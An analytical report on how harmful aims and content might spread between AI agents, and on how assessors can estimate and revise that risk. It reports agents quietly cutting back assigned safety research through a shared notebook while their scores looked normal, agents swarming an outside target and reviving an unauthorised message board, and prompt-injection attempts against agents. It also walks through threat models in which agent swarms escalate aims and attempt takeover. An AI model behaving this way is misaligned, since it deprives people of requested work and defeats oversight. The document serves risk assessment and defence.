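Papadopoulos and colleagues leave to future research whether agents' ability to persuade each other grows faster with capability than their ability to resist persuasion. Existing experiments don't separate the two abilities well. Anthropic's scouts followed a script, so only the listener changed from test to test. In its group decision experiments, all members ran the same model, so speakers and listeners improved together. The mind virus study's main comparison of models has the same problem, because both the speaker and the listener change when a chain of Haiku agents is replaced with a chain of Sonnet 4.6 agents.

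A direct measurement would test every persuader against every target. Suppose older models persuade each other 30 per cent of the time and newer models persuade each other 20 per cent of the time, but newer models persuade older ones 60 per cent of the time. Upgrading every agent would then reduce spread, but upgrading only the orchestrator and leaving its sub-agents on cheaper, older models would double the chance that each sub-agent adopts what the orchestrator passes on.

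Working for longer can also raise an agent's R, even if the agent is no more persuasive. An agent that meets one peer an hour has one contact if it works for an hour and 24 if it works for a full day. With p = 0.05, R rises from 0.05 to 1.2. A longer session also gives a monitor more time to notice the problem, so the outcome depends on how quickly monitoring catches it.

### From spread to catastrophe

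The best-known argument that spread could become catastrophic is Alex Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, May 2025). "Memetic" means that the values spread as ideas do in a culture. Mallen imagines an AI that sometimes objects to how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Its response is usually trivial, but occasionally it leaves a note in long-term memory to make later instances care more. Over many sessions, a passing concern could become a lasting value strong enough to motivate an attempt to take control of the developer.

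Anderson applies similar reasoning to groups. He argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from, and says his argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on indirect takeover risk from agent swarms. Together, Mallen's and Anderson's arguments rest on six premises:

1. Agents will have memories or shared files that carry information between sessions and between agents.
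2. Some agents will occasionally take up a harmful aim that goes beyond their task.
3. Ambitious aims will spread more than modest ones, because agents that hold them need help or lasting influence.
4. Monitoring and resets will remove the visible groups and leave the persistent, hidden ones.
5. A harmful aim will reach agents with access to something critical, such as the training of future models.
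6. Enough of these agents will act before anyone can stop them.

Mallen expected developers to add long-term memory because it is useful. Some systems already have a partial form of it in persona files, shared repositories and common notebooks.

There is evidence that agents take up harmful aims in some situations, but not that they carry those aims from one situation to the next. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, were trying to pass a particular test. Mallen worries that memory could turn such occasional misconduct into a consistent goal, and that audits before release would not catch it. A developer can build a large artificial memory for testing, but cannot easily reproduce the months of selection that determine which notes survive.

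The weakest premise is that ambitious aims spread better. Anderson argues that an agent with a large aim is less likely to succeed alone, so it seeks out others. As models improve, he expects fewer agents to get stuck on modest aims, so the ones that form swarms would be those with ambitious aims. But in the Hugging Face case, many agents were stuck because their tasks were impossible. More capable models would get stuck on those tasks too, so broken tasks could keep producing swarms with modest aims.

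How readily an aim spreads depends on both how often agents try to pass it on and how often they succeed. Suppose agents with an ambitious aim try to pass it on in 90 per cent of meetings and succeed in 10 per cent of those attempts, giving a p of 0.09. If agents with a modest aim try in only 20 per cent of meetings but succeed 60 per cent of the time, their p is 0.12, so the modest aim spreads better. In the mind virus experiments, harmful beliefs spread less readily than benign ones and often softened as agents reworded them, which gives some support to this possibility. Anderson himself says it is unclear which kind of goal spreads more readily after accounting for differences in how often agents try.

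As an example of selection by monitoring, he cites the new message board that OpenAI's agents set up after the company unknowingly cleared the old one. But the agents were probably repeating a habit learnt in training, not acting as a hidden group with a lasting aim.

A case inside Anthropic is better evidence that agents' aims can change in important work without anyone noticing. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), citing the company's August 2026 risk report, describes agents that were searching for new ways to get a certain behaviour out of models as part of safety research. One agent became concerned that the task amounted to optimising data to get past safety monitoring. It recognised that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and it recorded this in a shared notebook. Later agents did the same. The automatic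 scores looked normal, and three days passed before somebody noticed the slow progress and read the notebook.

The idea that spread here was a scruple, and it seems to have slowed research. It is unclear from the account whether later agents added notes of their own, so a single entry may have influenced all of them directly. Still, nobody had planted the idea, and it included no request to pass it on. A more harmful change of aim might have spread through the notebook in the same way. Agents have wide access to critical work at Anthropic, where Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into production, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports.

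Whether enough agents could act in time is mostly conjecture. Anderson cites theoretical work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can each accept correction but still resist it as a group. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gathered quickly but coordinated clumsily, and their target wasn't expecting them. To take over an AI developer, agents would have to overcome people who could cut off the agents' computing power.

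### Spread through training data

An idea can also pass from one generation of models to the next. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that agents' output could taint the data used to train later models, which might then produce more of the same. In their experiments, an agent that had adopted the AI-welfare message told another agent that the idea would remain in future training data even if both of them were erased.

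This route is slower than conversation because each generation takes months instead of minutes, but every copy of the new model starts with whatever it has learnt. Clearing contexts and files would not remove it, so the developer would have to retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that training models on text about misaligned AI can make them more likely to behave that way. Accounts of the Hugging Face attack will almost certainly appear in future training data. Anderson doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could make models more inclined to form swarms. Filtering out these accounts would help, though he warns that traits might still pass to new models if a model exposed to the events generated some of their training data.

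The loop continues only if the idea survives each round of training, which developers partly control. Mallen points out that online training, in which a developer keeps updating a model after release, does not always give the model a memory. If people decide which behaviour to reward, an agent has no obvious way to leave a message for its successors. The risk is greater if the developer trains the model directly on recent conversations and code so that it remembers them.

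### Replies to the argument

The Hugging Face swarm kept to its modest aim throughout. This is the most concrete evidence against rapid drift towards larger goals, though it comes from one incident that lasted less than a week. The incident also shows that agents can cause harm while pursuing a modest aim.

Anthropic's own record is also mildly reassuring. Anthropic says that each security incident it disclosed in July 2026 involved a single Claude instance, which stayed focused on its exercise and did not try to coordinate with other agents. But these incidents don't show that the models are unable or unwilling to coordinate, since the UK AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 agents do so in its tests.

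A commenter replying to Mallen on the Alignment Forum argues that selection among text memories after release should be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. If reinforcement learning did not produce a desire for power, the commenter reasons, selection among text memories probably won't either. The commenter accepts that this argument is weaker for a developer that works hard to prevent scheming during training but does nothing about it afterwards.

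The Hugging Face evidence mostly supports this reply, because OpenAI traced its agents' unauthorised communication largely to training. But the reply is based more on a comparison of the strength of selection than on its scale, and with 30,000 agents running at once, even weak selection acts on a large number of notes.

Correlated failure is also less dangerous than planned coordination, as Anderson accepts. Agents that secretly share a plan can behave well until the best moment to act, whereas agents that all react to the same file will act as soon as they read it, whether or not they are likely to succeed. That makes the second group easier to catch and less likely to have prepared for resistance. This lowers the chance of a takeover but does little to limit sudden damage, because 10,000 agents can all delete the wrong files without coordinating.

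Mallen called the risk speculative in 2025 because there were no clear examples. *How are AI agents used?* similarly said in March 2026 that what it called structural risks, the broad effects of using agents in place of people on a large scale, were mostly theoretical. The notebook case and the Hugging Face attack have since provided examples of agents taking up changed aims or harmful methods from each other. Neither is an example of agents spreading a desire for lasting power.

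### How developers rate the risk

Anthropic's published risk ratings are low but have risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

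Anthropic has also become less sure of how capable its models are. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), the August report says the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". That remark concerns an unreleased model and seems to apply mainly to the separate risk from automated research. It matters here too, because a developer that cannot measure capability well will find it hard to tell when an argument based on its models' limits no longer holds.

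None of these is a rating of spread between agents. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the report's three threat models as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Spread could contribute to misalignment, but a low rating for the whole category doesn't show how much attention spread received. *Safety's Second Way* argues that OpenAI and much of the AI safety community concentrate on single agents and neglect risks that arise between them, even when discussing the Hugging Face attack.

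The ratings also come from a company judging its own products. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the August report moderately good news and credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it could have withheld. This view assumes the company did not leave out the worst of them.

Anderson finds the August report thoughtful and its assessments of present risk broadly reasonable, but he argues that it underestimates very widespread correlated failures in the places where they would do the most damage. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) based part of its case on the claim that the company's models had no dangerous goals that stayed coherent across situations. Anderson argues that such evidence cannot rule out sudden misalignment, because agents without any lasting goal could still become misaligned together when they read the same material. He expects many of the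 August report's arguments to fail as models become more capable, especially if developers train more of them to work in groups.

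## How should an assessor reach a verdict on a given system, and when should it be revised?

An assessor can judge a system by estimating six quantities: how often seeds arise, how many agents each infected agent reaches, how often those agents adopt the content, how quickly they recover, how much harm an infected agent can do with its permissions, and how much of that harm is permanent. The first four determine how many agents become infected, and the last two determine how serious the resulting harm is.

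While R is below 1, the six combine into one estimate. R is the number of agents reached per day, times the chance that each adopts the content, times the number of days an infected agent stays active. Then:

lasting loss per year = seeds per year × 1/(1 − R) × harm per infected agent × share of harm that is permanent

For most systems, several of these inputs are guesses. An assessor should give each one a low, middle and high value and report the resulting range. Doing this also shows which input is most worth measuring next.

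### Measuring the six quantities

| Quantity | How to measure it | Present state of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Count deviations in ordinary logs and attacks from outside | Mostly guesswork for faults that arise by themselves |
| Reach | Use logs to map which agents read each other's messages and files | Good inside one organisation, poor outside it |
| Adoption | Plant harmless test content in a copy of the system and follow it over several hops | Some experiments, mostly in artificial settings |
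| Recovery | Plant a fault and time how long it takes to clean every agent and file | Mostly guesswork |
| Harm | List what each agent can do, alone or through others, and trace the cost of a planted error | Permissions are easy to list, but what infected agents would do with them is guesswork |
| Reversibility | Rehearse restoring systems and cancelling payments | Good where firms rehearse, poor once money or data has left the firm |

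Attacks from outside are the easiest seeds to look for. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an assessment of Moltbook that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents, about seven an hour. An attempt becomes a seed only if an agent adopts the instruction. Faults that start inside a system are harder to count, because public incident databases record only harms that have become public and so miss most of the failures that firms contain. A firm's own logs are the best source, though a log with no cases gives only an upper limit on the rate.

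An assessor should estimate reach from logs of what agents actually read, because agents can find channels that nobody planned. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work alone. In another case that Reid and colleagues cite, the security firm Zenity Labs got an OpenClaw agent to open a new chat channel and take messages from an attacker's bot. A diagram of that system's intended links would not have included the channel.

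A test of adoption should use the agents' real prompts, tasks and mix of models. Testers should plant both a message that asks agents to pass it on and a forbidden shortcut, in a sandbox where using the shortcut does no damage. The shortcut is needed because agents have often copied a peer's method to help with their own work.

Recovery can take much longer than noticing the problem. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Claude created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A person could see the error quickly, but the recovery time to use when calculating spread is the four days the agents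 spent searching.

Drills can provide better figures. The 2026 report suggests planting known faults in work sent to human reviewers for approval and counting how many they catch under a normal workload. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues suggests timing how long a manager takes to trace a problem to its source. Clean-up should be timed separately, until every sub-agent and shared file is clean, because shutting down an orchestrator can leave its sub-agents running.

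An assessor needs to count what an agent can get other agents to do as well as what it can do itself, because a list of its own permissions can understate the harm it could do. An agent that cannot make payments may ask one that can, and the second agent may assume that somebody has authorised the request. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" failure. The 2025 report proposes estimating the cost of the harm by planting one wrong figure in a sandboxed supply chain and adding up the resulting materials, overtime and shipping contracts.

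How much of the harm is permanent depends partly on where it happens. A firm can restore its own database if its backups work. Once an agent has sent money or data to another organisation, getting it back requires that organisation's cooperation or a legal dispute, and both take much longer than an agent takes to act.

### Raising exposure in stages

A 2025 report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, recommends testing a system in four stages: simplified simulations, a sandbox with realistic constraints, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. At each stage, testers check the predictions from the one before, and a mismatch is a reason to stop and investigate. This gives them a chance to find failures while the damage is still small and reversible.

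In a simulation, testers can run real agents in a virtual environment and add more until the system reaches a tipping point, cut off a tool, or replace one agent with a faulty one. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, is better for finding rare failures than repeated normal runs are. Once the system is live, the assessor can compare its messages, actions and reasoning with records from its launch. Language models can read these logs much faster than people, but Reid and colleagues advise checking the models' judgements against those of human readers, and checking again whenever the agents' tasks, models or connections change.

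Because simulations leave out much of the real world, the report suggests multiplying the failure rate they produce by a safety factor. If 2 per cent of runs fail and the factor is 3, the working estimate is 6 per cent. The size of the factor is a judgement about how realistic the simulation is. An assessor using this method for spread should start from the upper limit of 3/n if no runs fail, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. The assessor should also apply the factor to R, not to the final number of infections. For example, an R of 0.3 gives 1.4 infected agents per seed. Tripling that number gives 4.3, but tripling R to 0.9 gives ten.

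Pilots can mislead too, because the extra oversight may hide problems that appear when people monitor the agents less closely. If staff catch infected agents within half a day during the pilot but take two days afterwards, R quadruples even though the agents haven't changed.

The 2025 report covers only organisations that control all their agents. It analyses how likely failures are but leaves organisations to assess severity themselves, using questions it provides, such as how far and fast harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. The 2026 report extends the work to agents with different owners. Gradient Institute wrote it for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which had also supported the first report, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The 2026 report doesn't specify which controls an organisation must have or how much risk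 is acceptable.

Conventional risk management expects assessors to list everything a system might do before they approve it, and nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues suggest two possible ways round this. An organisation could approve each of an agent's plans instead of approving the agent once, or it could treat the agent somewhat like an apprentice and build up evidence over time. A verdict reached the second way is always provisional, and it has to rest on evidence from work as risky as the work the agent will do next.

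### Why tests of single agents cannot settle the matter

The right verdicts on two systems built from the same agent can be opposite, because testing that agent alone doesn't show how many others it would reach or how soon anyone would stop it. Suppose the agent adopts a message 20 per cent of the time. If each infected agent reaches three others before it recovers, R is 0.6 and outbreaks die out. If it reaches eight, R is 1.6 and outbreaks can grow.

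Single-agent scores also overstate how easily one agent can catch another's mistakes. The 2026 report cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A checking agent may therefore make the same mistake as the agent it checks. The report also cites a study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Mixing models helps, but the AI Village agents came from different companies and still accepted the same false list.

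Testing the whole system deals with much of this. Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults, such as a corrupted message or a missing sub-agent, and measuring whether the system contains them, amplifies them or recovers. Testers can then study spread without waiting for a rare fault to occur, but they don't learn how often such faults occur on their own.

Whole-system tests need many runs, however, because runs that start in the same state can end differently. An assessor needs about 300 runs without an outbreak to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 planted faults leads to one. If each run lasts a day and involves 50 agents, that is 15,000 agent-days. A one-day test may also miss habits that agents develop over months of adapting to each other, and the links between agents may change after the test.

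Developers publish their tests of a new model in a system card. An assessor cannot reach a verdict on a customer's system from the card alone, even if it includes multi-agent tests, because the customer chooses which other agents, files and permissions to combine with the model. Those tests can help the assessor estimate adoption if the card includes how many agents interacted, for how long, and whether the testers followed the content past its first recipient. A test of whether one agent resists a planted instruction covers only the first step of the spread. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous behaviour, writes that "we know very little" about how agents behave in complex, real-world groups, and warns that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into unwanted results.

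### When no single body governs all the agents

The 2026 report sorts systems into three tiers according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. In open environments, agents meet without a central authority.

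With singular governance, one organisation can investigate all six quantities and has the authority to reset every agent. With federated governance, each organisation sees only its own logs. An outbreak that infects two agents at each of ten firms could look like ten small anomalies, and no firm would have the records to connect them. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that participants agree in advance on shared identities for agents, logs that reveal tampering, joint tests in a common sandbox and a duty to report incidents. A firm whose partners refuse joint tests can build stand-ins for their agents, but the results will depend on its guesses about how those agents work.

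In an open environment, the assessor needs one verdict on a firm's own agents and another on the network as a whole. A firm can assess the risk to its own agents by treating infectious messages from outside as a source of seeds and limiting what its agents can do. It cannot do the same for the network, because nobody knows how many of the other agents are susceptible or what access their owners have given them. Nobody can order all those agents to be reset, either. Reid and colleagues advise firms to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. Following this advice protects the firm but does little to reduce R among everyone else's agents.

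Organisations can also misjudge which tier they are in. A customer-service agent designed to talk to people becomes part of a wider system when a customer uses another agent to ask the questions. The firm may still believe it governs every agent involved, when it governs only its own.

Many organisations currently have fewer links between agents than in the more alarming scenarios. Reid and colleagues consulted some industry representatives and found that, as of mid-2026, deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding. Assistants that work for different employees may still pass content to each other through shared documents and calendars, so reach in such firms is low but not zero.

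### Two invented cases

The firm and the network below are invented. Their numbers are too, except for the network's rate of attempted attacks, which matches the Moltbook figure. The firm has 50 coding agents with access to its production systems, the live software its customers use. The open network has 100,000 agents with few permissions.

| Quantity | Firm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds per year | 2.5 | 600 |
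| Agents reached per day | 4 | 20 |
| Chance of adoption | 10 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Days before recovery | 0.5 | 2 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Infected agents per seed | 1.25 | 5 |
| Infected agents per year | About 3 | 3,000 |
| Average harm per infected agent | $200,000 | $10 |
| Permanent share of harm | 40 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Lasting loss per year | $250,000 | $30,000 |

The firm's agents run 250,000 sessions a year, and one session in 100,000 produces a seed. One infected agent in ten damages production at a cost of $2 million, so the average loss is $200,000 per infected agent. Backups recover 60 per cent of the loss. On the network, the Moltbook rate implies about 61,600 attempted attacks a year, and one in 100 infects an agent. Each infected agent there wastes $10 of computing.

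The firm has about a thousandth as many infections as the network but loses eight times as much. Its losses are also concentrated in a damaging incident about once every three years, with a lasting cost of $800,000, while the network's losses are spread over thousands of owners who may barely notice them.

Spread also accounts for a much smaller share of the firm's expected loss than of the network's. If no agent ever infected another, the firm would still lose $200,000 a year from the seeds, whereas the network's loss would fall from $30,000 to $6,000. The network would therefore gain most from lowering R, and the firm from limiting permissions. If 40 of the firm's 50 agents needed a person's approval to change production, and the approval always worked, its expected loss would fall to about $50,000 with no change in spread.

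The ranking could easily reverse. If infected agents on the network took three days to recover instead of two, R would rise to 1.2. A single outbreak that took hold would then reach about 31,000 agents and cost $310,000, assuming that agents mix at random and cannot catch the content twice. With 600 seeds a year, at least one such outbreak would be almost certain.

An average can also hide a few agents with dangerous permissions, and in an open network, nobody may know that these agents exist. Suppose one network agent in 1,000 has the same kind of production access as the firm's agents. About three of these would become infected each year, adding $240,000 to the expected loss. The network's total would then be $270,000, slightly more than the firm's.

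The firm's estimate is just as uncertain. If its agents adopted content half the time, about the rate of infection in the mind virus chains, R would be 1, the formula would no longer work, and an outbreak could spread through much of the team. Busy coding agents are probably less susceptible, but the firm should test its own before relying on the 10 per cent figure.

### Triggers for revising the verdict

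New evidence should change the verdict by changing one or more of the six quantities. The table shows whether each trigger comes directly from a source or is inferred from its findings.

| Trigger | Direction of change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The same content spreads steadily through several model families | More serious | Inferred: Papadopoulos and colleagues found that spread depended heavily on the model |
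| A message keeps spreading among warned agents | More serious | Inferred: the warning stopped spread in their tests |
| Investigators confirm a large outbreak in the wild | More serious | Inferred: their search of Moltbook found no very successful spread |
| Agents gain standing instructions they can edit | More serious | Source: Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Other organisations' agents join the system | More serious | Source: Reid and colleagues, 2026 report |
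| Human oversight falls after a pilot | More serious | Source: Reid and colleagues, 2025 report |
| Agents gain permission to take irreversible actions | More serious | Inferred from the 2026 report's account of actions across organisations |
| The model, prompt or tools change | Unknown until retested | Source: Reid and colleagues, 2025 report |
| Tests over several hops show greater resistance | Less serious | Inferred from the differences in susceptibility that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured |
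| Drills show faster detection and clean-up | Less serious | Inferred from the recovery controls in the 2026 report |

The same trigger can affect two systems very differently. *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other* reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues expect the risk to grow as agents gain more control over their own prompts and long-term memory. Editable instructions roughly tripled R in the mind virus chains. If they did the same in the invented cases, the firm's R would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and its expected loss would double to $500,000. The network's R would rise from 0.8 to 2.4, far above the threshold for large outbreaks.

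Some triggers need a clear definition before they can be applied. A reasonable standard for steady spread would be an infection rate that stays level for at least five hops, in models from three developers, among agents with ordinary work to do. These numbers are a judgement, but choosing them in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. To confirm an outbreak in the wild, investigators would need records of newly infected agents infecting others after the original accounts had stopped posting; repeated phrases alone would not be enough.

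A message that infects warned agents would matter most in systems that rely on the warning as their main defence. The verdict would change little if the message only occasionally infected a warned agent and spread no further. If it spread for several hops among warned agents running different models, that would greatly weaken the case that the risk is easy to stop, even if nobody had yet used the message outside a laboratory.

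Changes of model or prompt are easy to overlook because they happen so often. According to the 2025 report, rewording a prompt or adding a tool can in effect create a different agent. Repeating every test after each small edit would be impractical, but an operator could test with a few planted faults after every change and save the full set of tests for new models, permissions and connections.

An assessor generally needs more evidence to revise a verdict downward than upward, because one well-documented outbreak proves that content can spread under real conditions, while a month without one may only mean that no seed arose. Planted faults give better evidence of improvement than a month without an outbreak, since they test the system whether or not a real seed appears. If such tests showed that a warning made agents immune, and half the agents on the invented network carried it, both the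 number of seeds and R would halve. Expected losses would then fall from $30,000 to about $5,000 a year, provided the unwarned agents were not clustered together.
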